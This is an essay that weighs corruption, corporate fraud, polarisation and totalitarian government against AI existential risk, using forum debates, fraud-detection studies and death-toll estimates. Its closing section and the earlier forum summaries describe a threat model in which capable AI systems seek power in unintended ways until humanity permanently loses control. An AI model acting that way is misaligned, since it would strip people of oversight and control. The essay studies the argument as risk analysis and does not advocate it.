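# Human institutional risk and AI risk: should corruption in companies and governments take priority over work on safe AI?

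## What is being compared, and where did the argument begin?

Human institutional risk is the danger that companies, governments and other organisations harm the people they exist to serve, through corruption, fraud or the decay of political trust. AI risk here means the danger that highly capable artificial intelligence does harm on a very large scale, at worst by ending humanity. Money and skilled people are scarce, so donors, researchers and officials have to choose between the two or divide their effort. Some hold that corruption and fraud should come first because they do so much damage now. Others reply that AI could do far greater damage, or that dysfunctional organisations will not build safe AI.

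### Corruption, fraud and polarisation

In everyday speech, corruption mostly means bribery. Political theorists have added the idea of institutional corruption, which is influence that turns an organisation away from its stated purpose, whether or not it is illegal. Dennis Thompson developed the idea in the 1990s in his work on ethics in the US Congress. He distinguished it from individual corruption, in which an official takes a private gain, as when a judge sells a verdict. In institutional corruption, an official accepts something that political life allows, such as a campaign contribution, in a way that damages the legislature's work. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor and campaigner on election finance, later emphasised systems of influence that are legal and that the people inside them may even think ethical. An example is a legislature whose members break no law but spend their time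 pleasing donors.

The American sociologist Edwin Sutherland introduced the term "white-collar crime" in 1939 for crimes that respectable people of high status commit in the course of their work. He was arguing against colleagues who explained crime by poverty. The type that matters most here is white-collar fraud, in which people in positions of trust in a business or public office deceive others for money.

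The most damaging kind of corruption may be control fraud, in which the head of a company or state uses the organisation to commit fraud and disables its checks. William Black, a former bank regulator, drew the theory from the collapse of American savings and loan associations (local mortgage lenders) in the 1980s. In Black's account, quoted in Bruce Schneier's blog post *Control Fraud* (2010), the chief executive can turn the accountants and internal auditors into allies because he can hire and fire them. He picks a top-tier outside audit firm because its reputation reassures creditors. The company then reports record profits while it is insolvent, and he takes the money out through salary, bonuses and share options, all of which look normal. Black adds that such frauds come in waves because, where enforcers have too few staff and too little will, fraud is profitable and more executives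 try it.

Several of Schneier's readers thought "control fraud" was a pretentious new name for an old problem. One argued, with good reason, for keeping the name because an ordinary fraudster gets around the checks, whereas a control fraudster first takes over the people who run them. By that test, Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud came to light in 2008, was an ordinary fraudster, because no law required him to have internal auditors he could corrupt. Other readers doubted that only a chief executive can commit control fraud. They pointed to Enron, where by some accounts the chief executive's subordinates ran the scheme.

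Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the opposing party's supporters, rather than disagreement about policy. Two voters can want the same tax rates and still think each other immoral. Political scientists often measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party. It fits awkwardly beside fraud because it is not an act that anyone can be charged with. People include it on the list because it makes compromise harder and reduces trust in public institutions, an effect Black also attributes to control fraud.

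### Friendly AI, misalignment and existential risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), brought the term friendly AI into use in the early 2000s. It means highly capable AI whose goals are good for humanity, now usually called aligned or safe AI. A forum post of the period, *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI*, uses a looser definition, under which an AI is friendly if its actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

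An AI system can be aligned without being friendly, because it could do exactly what its owner wants and harm everyone else. The same forum post raises the possibility that if whoever builds advanced AI first gains a large advantage, they may use it selfishly. This matters for the comparison because the owner could easily be a corrupt company or government.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in 2002. This definition would also cover a tyranny that nobody could ever remove, so a failure of government that extreme is an existential risk with or without AI.

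### The forum texts of 2010–2012

The two vocabularies came together on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning that Yudkowsky started in 2009 and whose readers took friendly AI seriously, in response to a criticism of that idea. On 29 October 2010, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear argument for the institute's view and had to construct one himself. In his version, an advanced general AI built without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very fast and become superhuman. Its values would probably have too little in common with human ones for it to keep people happy, or keep them around at all. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he did not accept the premises.

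One LessWrong reader answered that the scary idea extended something already happening. He wrote that parties chase campaign funds, companies chase money and governments chase growth figures, and that nobody has managed to stop them, even though none of these systems is as intelligent as a well-educated person. He asked how anyone would curb something smarter. Another reader replied that the same political and cultural systems had apparently left people better off than a hundred years before. A third asked the commenter to write his point up as an essay.

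Before he did so, a user called David_Allen approached the question through crime. He had read Schneier's post, and on 3 November he published his own under the same title, *Control Fraud* (2010). He noted that friendly AI was an important topic on the site and raised the question of friendly companies and governments. He described a government in the hands of fraudsters as "wireheaded", a term for a creature or machine that stimulates its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was for. Then he asked whether the methods for building friendly AI could improve other kinds of systems.

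The first commenter to answer said that economists already had a large literature on this under the name of the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your interests when you cannot fully observe them. The commenter was not sure that friendly AI research had anything to add. A reply argued that friendliness only ever holds within some context, and that cross-checking controls widen that context. An industrial robot may be safe inside a cage and dangerous outside it, so a factory adds independent inspectors or proximity sensors. Similarly, a state adds branches of government that check one another. The writer of the reply thought such controls essential to any practical friendly AI. If that is right, people who study institutions and people who study AI have methods to share. It gives no reason to put either problem ahead of the other, and David_Allen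 did not propose to.

His readers also argued over whether a head of government who loots the state breaks any law. Some said he could presumably change the law to protect himself. Others pointed out that the office might not give him that power, and that he would at least have to make the change in public, perhaps with the legislature's help. The exchange helps show why Thompson and Lessig did not want to make illegality the test of corruption.

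The promised essay, *Imperfect Levers* (blogospheroid, 2010), appeared on 17 November 2010, apparently by the same commenter. He argued that an organisation is a lever that lets people reach goals far beyond their individual strength. But as it grows, its managers steer by measures and incentives, and the people in it do what earns the reward. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. After the founders lose control, the organisation loses its original purpose. Companies end up seeking money at the expense of the value that money is supposed to represent.

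The second half of the essay applies the argument to AI. Blogospheroid expected corporations and governments to be at the forefront of building general AI, probably at first as a close-knit team of people and computers. That team would pursue whatever the organisation rewarded. A government might reward maintaining power over a certain set of people, and a corporation might reward making money without getting into legal trouble. Greater intelligence would make the team better at pursuing these narrow aims without broadening them, and competition between such systems would soon eliminate compassion. He thought corporate AI might be slightly safer than government AI, since it would probably crash the money system but would not fire nuclear weapons at rivals. He did not want to abolish organisations, which he credited with unprecedented prosperity.

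Readers objected to both halves of his argument. He used examples to support the claim that organisations lose their purpose, and one commenter, JenniferRM, asked for studies to support each of them. As she understood the sociology of religion, religious movements tend to become more liberal over time, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's account of compassionate movements becoming rigid churches. She also thought companies had only ever aimed to create value they could charge for, rather than value in general, so they had no wider purpose to lose. Some readers thought he had the economics wrong in his main example, the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases of that month.

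A commenter called Jack went for the step to AI. The worry only works, he said, if the harm that companies do follows from their incentives. Much of it might follow from mistakes. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico had happened that spring, and Jack thought it exactly the kind of event that a company run by a general AI would try to avoid. This is a real crux. To the extent that institutions fail through error, more intelligence helps. Where they fail because the failure pays, more intelligence makes things worse, and blogospheroid is right to fear it. Black's looters belong in the second group. (Whether corporations are themselves a kind of AI, which some of the same readers disputed, is a separate question.)

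None of this drew much attention. In the November 2010 archive on GreaterWrong (2010), a site that mirrors LessWrong, David_Allen's post has 19 points from readers' votes and *Imperfect Levers* has 5, compared with 152 for the month's most popular post.

A sharper remark comes from a comment thread of about the same time, under *Rationality & Criminal Law*, a post on defects in Western criminal justice. One participant wrote that reducing existential risk is "for dessert", because society has so many failures that are easier to see. The example given was war spending rather than corruption. The United States had spent a trillion dollars on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and one per cent of that would have put $10 billion into research on longer life. When someone objected that reducing the risk is how one gets to have dessert, the participant fully agreed that friendly AI is the single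 most important problem. The complaint was about perception rather than priority. Hardly anyone had noticed the problem before the late 1990s, and the participant saw little hope that a world unable to fix its obvious failures would even consider less visible ones.

The fullest case for reform came about a year later. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, had published a long list of open problems in AI safety and possible strategies. It was circulating by 28 December 2011, the date of the Hacker News thread *So You Want to Save the World* (2011). A commenter on LessWrong objected that Muehlhauser seemed to assume that society had harnessed corporations safely. The commenter argued that corporations and governments already hold most of the world's power and resources, so one of them will probably build advanced AI first. Building friendly AI is much harder than building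 just any AI, the commenter reasoned, and an organisation that is not itself friendly will lack the motive to do the extra work. Reforming these organisations is therefore part of saving the world. For governments the commenter proposed changes to voting systems and campaign finance, and for companies union regulation and stricter standards of governance and transparency.

The commenter acknowledged that more democratic does not mean more friendly, and that the gap may be wide. The commenter had also favoured these reforms before connecting them with AI, and invited readers to discount the argument as a possible rationalisation. Another participant replied, and the commenter accepted, that the goals really belong to the people who control corporations and governments rather than to the institutions themselves. The task is then to align those people's interests with the interests of everyone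 they represent, which is again the principal–agent problem.

### Three claims

These writers, and many people since, treat three claims as one: that corruption, fraud and polarisation do more harm than AI, that society should deal with them first, and that reforming institutions is part of making AI safe. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others.

Somebody could believe that corruption does more harm than AI and still want AI safety to come first, because AI is moving faster. It is also possible to work on campaign finance because AI seems by far the greater danger, as the commenter under Muehlhauser's post proposed to do. The forum texts rely heavily on the claim that reform is part of AI safety, but they contain almost no support for the claim that corruption does more harm. The closest is Black's statement that a single large control fraud can cost more than all other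 property crime combined, which compares fraud with burglary and theft rather than with AI.

### Four meanings of "outrank"

Much of the remaining confusion comes from the word "outrank", or "priority", which has at least four meanings.

Total harm is the simplest meaning. The claim that corruption does more harm relies only on this meaning, but it also needs a time period and a way of handling probability. Corruption does harm every year with near certainty. The worst harm from AI is a possibility, so a fair comparison multiplies its size by its probability. Two people who agree on every fact may still rank the two risks differently if one counts only this year's losses and the other counts expected losses over a century.

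Marginal return is the good that the next unit of money or work would do. It can differ greatly from the total value at stake. *Politics as Charity*, another LessWrong post, quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's rough guess that the right result in the 2008 US presidential election was worth about $10 trillion to the world. If a single vote had one chance in 100 million of deciding the election (a figure chosen for illustration), it was worth $100,000. The same reasoning applies to whole problems. Suppose one problem is a hundred times as large as another but already has ten thousand times as many people working on it. If each doubling of the workforce solves the same share of either problem, the next person does a hundred times more good on the smaller one. When the claim that reform is part of AI safety is used as advice, it has to be about marginal return. An hour spent on voting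 reform must then improve safety more than an hour spent on the AI systems themselves, or on the audits and security work around them, rather than merely help.

The claim that society should deal with corruption first is a claim about order in time. A task may have to come first without being larger or more rewarding, as foundations come before a roof. To show that AI safety must wait, one would have to show either that it cannot succeed until institutions are better or that delaying it would do little harm. If different people can do both kinds of work at once, there may be no order to settle. Reformers who want governments to build safe AI also face a deadline, because they have to mend those governments before the AI is built.

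The two problems can also be ranked by how much public attention they should get in headlines, speeches and parliamentary time. People who complain that talk of AI catastrophe drowns out present wrongs are usually ranking them this way. None of the three claims depends on this ranking or establishes it. A problem can fill the newspapers while very few people work on it, and someone can consistently want fewer headlines about AI and more engineers and inspectors working to make it safe.

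## How much harm do corruption, fraud and polarisation do?

Ranking corruption against AI by total harm requires a figure for the harm corruption does. The most common figure, $2.6 trillion a year or 5 per cent of world output, seems to have no basis, although the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have both repeated it.

### The $2.6 trillion figure

Cecilie Wathne and Matthew Stephenson traced the figure for U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway. In *The credibility of corruption statistics*, they tried to find the origins of ten global figures that large organisations like to quote. The $2.6 trillion figure first appeared prominently in *Clean Business Is Good Business*, published in 2008 by the International Chamber of Commerce, Transparency International and other bodies. It credited the World Bank without naming a document.

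The same bullet point put bribes at over $1 trillion a year, a figure that does have a known source, a 2005 paper by Daniel Kaufmann of the World Bank Institute. Wathne and Stephenson found no estimate of the cost of corruption in that paper, but they did find a remark that money laundering might amount to between 2 and 5 per cent of world output. They guess, and stress that it is a guess, that somebody skimmed the paper, mistook the top of that range for the cost of corruption and multiplied it by 2006 world output of $51.5 trillion, which gives about $2.6 trillion. Ten years later the UN Secretary-General told an audience that $2.6 trillion was stolen every year, which is a different quantity that nobody had ever tried to estimate.

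Kaufmann's estimate of bribes is at least based on survey data. His team used two surveys in which managers estimated what firms like theirs paid in bribes, one covering 81 countries and the other 104, and household surveys in 16 countries. To extend the household results worldwide, the team assumed that household bribes rise linearly as a country's score for controlling corruption falls. The team tried 138 combinations of assumptions and, leaving out the extremes, got totals from $604 billion to $1.76 trillion. Kaufmann called $1 trillion a reasonable midpoint, and most people who quoted him left out the range. His team never published its full method, and most of the surveys date from around 2000.

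A bribe moves money from one person to another, so even an exact total of bribes would not measure the cost of corruption, which could be far lower or far higher. If a driver gives a policeman $20 to waive a fine, the world is about as rich as before. If a contractor gives an official $1 million to approve a $100 million bridge that nobody needs, the loss is close to $100 million.

Wathne and Stephenson gave none of the ten figures U4's grade of "credible". They called six problematic and four unfounded, including the claim that corruption takes 10 to 30 per cent of spending on public infrastructure. U4 had quoted some of the ten in its own publications.

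But Wathne and Stephenson warn that some of the figures may greatly understate the harm from corruption. Surveys miss part of it because people do not like to admit to bribery. Kraay and Murrell (2016), in *Misunderestimating Corruption*, mixed ordinary questions with questions that use a random device, such as a coin toss, to hide what any one person's answer means. They used the pattern of answers in ten countries to estimate how many people were not answering candidly, and so how far ordinary surveys fall short.

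### Fraud that nobody discovers

There is much better evidence for large American companies. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud is never discovered. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest audit firms, after the Enron scandal of 2001. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed companies in the United States, and all of them had to find a new auditor. The new auditors had strong reasons to search the books for anything Andersen had missed, as did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and journalists. Companies with other auditors faced less suspicion.

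The share of companies caught in fraud depends on how many commit it and on how likely a fraud is to come to light:

Pr(fraud and caught) = Pr(fraud) × Pr(caught, given fraud)

Researchers can observe only the left-hand side. To get at the rest, Dyck and his co-authors make two assumptions. One is that before the collapse Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as other companies did. Pr(fraud) is then the same for both groups and cancels out when one group's equation is divided by the other's. The other assumption is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, which makes their chance of detection 1. That leaves:

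chance of detection in normal times = rate of caught fraud at other companies ÷ rate of caught fraud at Andersen's former clients

Dyck and his co-authors counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so fear of the new scrutiny cannot have reduced their number. The ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors discovered and 0.34 for accounts that companies had to restate for more than clerical errors. Pooling these gives a best estimate of 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about two frauds in three stay hidden in normal times.

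Between 1998 and 2005, an average of 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. In these cases, companies accused of misleading investors settled for at least $3 million, so no court ruled on whether anyone meant to deceive. If 33 per cent of such frauds come to light, then about 10 per cent of large companies were committing one, with an interval of 7 to 14 per cent.

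The evidence supports the assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than other companies, even though a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice (the Supreme Court later overturned the verdict unanimously). Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of fraud for 1998–2000, and Andersen's clients came out no worse on any of them after allowing for size, industry and similar differences. They also repeated the exercise for 2004–2006, when the scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference. The assumption of perfect detection is surely false, since even a determined auditor misses things, but that error makes the estimate too low. If some of the frauds at Andersen's former clients also stayed hidden, the normal detection rate is lower than 0.33 and there is more undiscovered fraud than estimated.

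The extrapolation to 10 per cent is less certain. For securities fraud as a whole, the experiment gives a detection rate of 0.47, which would mean that about 7 per cent of companies are fraudulent. Dyck and his co-authors prefer 0.33 because the experiment works poorly for cases such as price-fixing, which a new auditor is unlikely to uncover. That is reasonable, but it means the 10 per cent figure depends on their judgement and is not a lower bound.

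They then estimate the cost of fraud. Earlier research found that a company loses about 25 per cent of its share value, mostly through lost reputation, when its fraud is exposed. Companies that appear to manipulate their accounts but have not been exposed earn their shareholders about 11 per cent a year less than others. Weighting these losses by the proportions of fraud that are detected and undetected gives an average loss of about 16 per cent per fraudulent company. With a tenth of companies committing fraud, the total is 1.6 per cent of the value of all listed American companies each year, or $254 billion in 2004 and $830 billion in 2021.

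The dollar figures are less reliable than the detection rate. The 2021 figure applies a rate from around 2000 to a much larger stock market. The calculation also appears to count the one-off loss on discovery again for every year a fraud runs. That would overstate the losses, because the 241 securities frauds in the sample lasted nearly two years on average (464 fraud-years in total). But the calculation leaves out lost jobs and pensions, unpaid suppliers and losses to lenders.

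### What fraud examiners think

Companies and consultants most often quote a still larger estimate, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), the professional body that certifies fraud investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) puts fraud losses at more than $5.5 trillion a year worldwide. The ACFE invited the investigators it certifies to describe the largest case each had investigated since January 2024, and the 2,402 usable replies account for $3.4 billion in losses. It calculated the global figure, which is about 1,600 times as large, separately, by multiplying world output ($110.98 trillion in 2024) by 5 per cent, the share of revenue that the examiners believe a typical organisation loses to fraud.

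The multiplication does not quite make sense either, because revenue and output are different things. When a miller sells flour to a baker and the baker sells bread, both sales count as revenue, but the flour counts only once in world output. If organisations really lost 5 per cent of revenue, the total would be well above $5.5 trillion.

The opinion has also hardly moved in sixteen years. Security Magazine (2010) reported the same 5 per cent from the association's 2010 edition, which projected it to $2.9 trillion, and ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) gave the same figure. Over those years the headline total nearly doubled because the world economy grew, while the median loss per case fell from $160,000 to $104,000.

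The survey's case files are more useful because they fit what William Black wrote about fraud at the top. Owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. Victim organisations dismissed 75 per cent of the employees but only 52 per cent of the owners and executives. They gave no internal punishment to 12 per cent of the owners and executives, compared with 2 per cent of the employees. But the survey covers only fraud that people commit against their own organisation. It excludes companies that cheat customers on the chief executive's orders, so it misses much of what Black meant by control fraud.

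There is no reliable figure for the worldwide cost of corruption and fraud. Fraud at large American companies alone probably costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and a fair guess for the total is a few per cent of world output. That guess could be several times too high or too low, and any comparison with AI should allow for this.

### Deaths from corruption

In 2010, a magnitude 7 earthquake in Haiti killed at least tens of thousands of people, while one of the same magnitude in New Zealand killed nobody. In *Corruption kills*, Ambraseys and Bilham (2011) argued that corruption explained much of the difference in earthquake deaths between countries. Each stage of construction covers up the one before, so a builder can leave steel out of a column and bribe the inspector not to look before plaster hides the omission.

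Poor countries tend to be corrupt, however, and poverty also leads to weak buildings. To separate the effects of corruption and poverty, Ambraseys and Bilham compared countries' scores on Transparency International's index of perceived corruption with their income per head. About 83 per cent of deaths from buildings collapsing in earthquakes over the previous thirty years occurred in countries perceived as more corrupt than their income would predict.

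Collapsing dwellings have killed an average of 18,300 people a year since 1980, and 83 per cent of those deaths, about 15,000 a year, were in the countries below the line. That is the most that corruption in those countries could account for, and the true number must be smaller, since some buildings would have collapsed even with honest inspectors. Ambraseys and Bilham acknowledge that their correlation does not cleanly separate corruption from poverty, though they think corruption probably explains a large part of the toll in these countries. They also had to assume that countries were about as corrupt in the 1980s as the index rated them after 1995, and many of the buildings were older still. A few huge earthquakes dominate the total. The 83 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the people in earthquake zones live in these countries.

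*Public Sector Corruption and Major Earthquakes* (Monica Escaleras, Nejat Anbarci and Charles Register, 2007) gives the link some independent statistical support. It examined 344 large earthquakes between 1975 and 2003 and found more deaths where the public sector was more corrupt, after allowing for factors such as the earthquake's strength and the country's level of development.

Turkey's earthquakes show why it is hard to estimate corruption's share of the harm. Around 18,000 people died in the Izmit earthquake of 1999, and a European Geosciences Union blog post reports that half the structures in the damage zone broke the building rules. Some of the builders may have paid bribes, and others may have been ignorant or poor. In 2018, shortly before an election, the Turkish government let owners of illegal buildings pay a fee to make them legal. This required no bribes, but if the government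 did it for votes, it would count as institutional corruption, because the state gave up the purpose of its own safety rules. Earthquakes in February 2023 killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, but nobody knows how many of them would have lived without the amnesty.

One worldwide estimate of deaths from corruption comes fairly close to being usable. Matthieu Hanf and colleagues (2011) compared child mortality with perceived corruption in 178 countries, allowing for income, health spending, sanitation and other factors. They calculated that if every country had a perfect score on the corruption index, about 140,000 fewer children under five would die each year, or 1.6 per cent of all deaths at that age. U4 rates this figure as problematic too, though closer to credible than most. A small change in the estimated effect of corruption, well within the margin of error, changes the total enormously.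 The calculation also treats each step on the index as equally large, and nobody knows whether it is. The estimate is biased downwards if corruption makes countries poorer and their hospitals worse, because holding income and health spending constant removes some of that harm. Hanf and his colleagues wrote only that corruption *could* explain these deaths, but most of the organisations that quoted them left out that qualification.

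### OxyContin

The best-documented corporate case is the marketing of OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma launched in the United States in 1996. In 2007 an affiliated company pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug with intent to defraud or mislead. Its sales staff had told doctors that OxyContin was less addictive and less prone to abuse than other opioids. In 2020 Purdue itself pleaded guilty to three more federal crimes, including conspiracies to pay illegal kickbacks.

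According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, nearly 645,000 Americans died of overdoses involving opioids between 1999 and 2021. Purdue can't be blamed for all of these deaths, because other companies also sold opioids and most of the deaths in later years involved illegal fentanyl. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, by Abby Alpert, William Evans and colleagues (2022), isolates OxyContin's effect by comparing states. When the drug came out, five states required doctors to write prescriptions for such drugs on triplicate forms, with one copy going to the state. Purdue expected doctors there to avoid the paperwork, so it marketed OxyContin less in those states. Overdose deaths then rose much faster in the other states, including deaths from heroin and fentanyl years later, as people who had started on pills switched to those drugs. Alpert and her co-authors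 estimate that the other states would have had roughly a third fewer overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017 if their exposure to OxyContin had been as low. Overdoses of all drugs killed about 700,000 Americans over most of that period, so the effect was probably well over 100,000 deaths.

This is the effect of introducing and promoting the drug. Honest marketing would also have sold some OxyContin, and some of those patients would have died, so fraud caused only part of the effect, and no study has measured that part directly. The case is still far better evidence than a correlation between countries, because it has a guilty plea, a mechanism and a comparison group.

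The government's part is harder to classify. The Food and Drug Administration approved a label with the unproven statement that the drug's slow release was believed to reduce its potential for abuse. The official who oversaw the review later took a job at Purdue. No court found that the job was a reward, but Dennis Thompson's idea of institutional corruption can apply even if it was not.

### What polarisation does to democracies

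Polarisation rarely kills anyone directly. The main worry is that it weakens the institutions that restrain bad rulers. In *What Happens When Democracies Become Perniciously Polarized?*, Jennifer McCoy and Benjamin Press (2022) found 52 episodes since 1950 in which a democracy had split into two mutually distrustful political camps. The country's democratic rating fell in half of them. The United States was the only established Western democracy that had been so polarised for so long.

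Half is a high rate, but it does not show that polarisation caused the damage. A leader who wants to take over the courts has good reason to stir up hatred of the opposition first, as part of the plan. The ratings of polarisation and of democracy also both come from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which relies on the judgements of country experts. An expert who is alarmed about one may well rate the other more harshly.

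Experiments with voters have produced mixed results. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (*Democracy in America?*, 2020) asked Americans to choose between made-up candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures such as ignoring court rulings. Only a small fraction of voters abandoned their own party's candidate over such measures. That fits the theory that people who dislike the other side enough will forgive almost anything on their own. But David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood (*Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not*, 2023) changed how warmly people felt towards the opposing party and found no effect on their support for democratic norms. Short experiments may miss what years of hostility do to a country.

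Democracy has been declining. In its *Democracy Report 2025*, V-Dem counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. About 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies. Forty-five countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 more democratic. This decline can't all be counted as harm from polarisation, because coups, wars and ambitious rulers also contribute to it.

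Researchers had a rare chance during the Covid pandemic to link party politics to deaths. Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz (2023) matched 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter registration records. For each party, they compared actual deaths with the number expected in normal times, given people's age and county. From March 2020 to December 2021, the excess death rate was 2.8 percentage points higher among registered Republicans than among registered Democrats. Almost all of the gap arose after vaccines were available to every adult, when the Republican rate was 7.7 points, or 43 per cent, higher. The gap was wider in counties with lower vaccination rates.

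The timing makes vaccination the obvious explanation, though the researchers did not know which individuals had been vaccinated. Some Republicans may have refused the vaccine because they associated it with Democrats, which would be an effect of affective polarisation. Others may have distrusted medical authorities or objected to government mandates without disliking Democrats. The study also covers only two states, and most of the gap was in Ohio. It is good evidence that a partisan divide led to deaths, but weaker evidence of how many would have been prevented if the two sides had disliked each other less.

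### The worst governments

Governments that nobody could stop have done far more harm than anything described so far. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise the country quickly, killed between 16.5 and 45 million people from 1959 to 1961. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared showed in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015) that the countryside as a whole still had enough food to avoid mass starvation. The death rate was also higher in places that grew more food per head, the opposite of what happens in an ordinary famine.

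Their explanation is how the state collected grain. It based quotas on each region's expected harvest, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when the harvest fell short. Where forecasts had been highest, officials took food that people needed to live. Meng and her co-authors conclude that this policy accounts for a large part of the deaths.

According to many histories of the famine, local officials exaggerated their harvests because their superiors rewarded high figures and punished anyone who reported failure. This was a deadly principal–agent problem, in which the government could not see the harvests itself and relied on officials who had reason to lie. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because newspapers report hunger and governments that ignore it lose elections.

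Deliberate killing adds tens of millions more. The political scientist R. J. Rummel, in *Death by Government* (1994), estimated that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. Other scholars think his total is too high and object that he used the midpoints of wide ranges of published guesses. A third of his figure would still be more than half a million deaths a year, several times the estimate for children who die because of corruption.

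It seems better to attribute these deaths to unaccountable power than to corruption. A party that starves the peasants it claims to represent has abandoned its stated purpose, but bribes did not cause the Great Famine, and many of the officials responsible believed in what they were doing. Corruption and polarisation matter here mainly because they can help to create such power, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much more likely they make it. The comparison with AI depends heavily on that estimate. If a decade of severe partisan hatred adds even a small chance of a murderous dictatorship, the expected deaths could exceed all those that researchers have attributed to corruption itself.

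### Can a bad government be an existential risk?

These regimes were terrible, but they all ended or softened, and humanity recovered. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers the possibility of a world government that controls almost every part of life for a thousand years or more. Such a regime would be an existential risk even if the population survived.

Caplan first asked why past totalitarian states did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union became milder after Stalin died in 1953, and China after Mao died in 1976, because their successors were less committed and feared becoming victims if the terror returned. Richer and freer neighbours made this easier by showing people inside the regime a better way to live. To last, a totalitarian state would have to solve the problem of succession and get rid of its neighbours. A single world government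 would have no neighbours, and Caplan thought that technology might help with succession through longer lives for leaders, better surveillance, or genetic screening for obedience.

Caplan put the chance that such a regime will arise in the next thousand years, and then last for a thousand, at 5 per cent. His figure rises to 25 per cent if the world ends up with one government, and drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall. He is open about the fact that these are guesses, and there is no data from which anyone could derive them. Comparing them is still informative, because they imply that nearly all of the danger depends on rival states disappearing.

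In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann observe that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had high levels of narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends), which psychologists call dark traits. People with these traits may be more willing than others to lie and kill for power, and so more likely to get it in a chaotic country. Once in charge, they may start wars, refuse compromise and enjoy cruelty for its own sake. Althaus and Baumann worry most about such people gaining control of powerful new technology, which could let them make their rule permanent or cause suffering on an unprecedented scale.

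The argument risks being circular. Psychologists cannot examine dead dictators, so people may infer a sadistic character from the atrocities and then use that character to explain them. Institutions may also matter more than personality. Cruel and narcissistic people live in every country, but in most democracies they cannot order a massacre. In discussion with readers, one author agreed that checks on malevolent leaders probably work well in stable democracies, and thought structural reform more promising overall than their own proposals, though also less neglected.

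Without new technology, a government seems very unlikely to permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Dictators die, their heirs fight over power, and neighbouring countries interfere. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and totalitarian states have lasted decades at most. North Korea has lasted the longest. It was founded in 1948, has twice passed power within one family, and governs about 0.3 per cent of the world's people.

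Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because they have existed since 1945 and a reckless or malevolent leader could start a war with them tomorrow. Such a war could kill more people than all the famines and massacres of the twentieth century. It is much less certain that it could end humanity. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in a thousand over the next hundred years. Institutional failure accounts for only part of that risk, because a false alarm or a misjudgement in a crisis can also start a war between well-run states.

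## Is the risk from AI still speculative?

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated about a one in ten chance that AI not aligned with human values would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. That is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, even though nuclear weapons have already destroyed two cities. People who want to prioritize corruption often object that fraud is well documented, whereas AI catastrophe is speculative.

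"Speculative" can mean that nobody has observed a danger, that nobody can put a probability on it, or that it depends on a long chain of assumptions. A danger can be speculative in one of these senses but not the others. For example, nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate the odds from craters and orbits. Two world wars have happened, but nobody can calculate the chance of a third.

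### From a capable system to a catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument about misaligned AI into six steps and estimated the probability that each would hold by 2070, given that the earlier ones did. The argument concerns systems that can make and carry out plans, understand their own situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion.

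| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage (over $1 trillion, say) | 65% |
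| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 per cent.

People can test each link in a chain like this separately. Someone who became certain of the first two steps and changed nothing else would raise their estimate from 5 per cent to about 10. But a known weakness of the method is that almost any event looks unlikely when split into enough steps, especially if people forget that each probability assumes the earlier steps have already happened.

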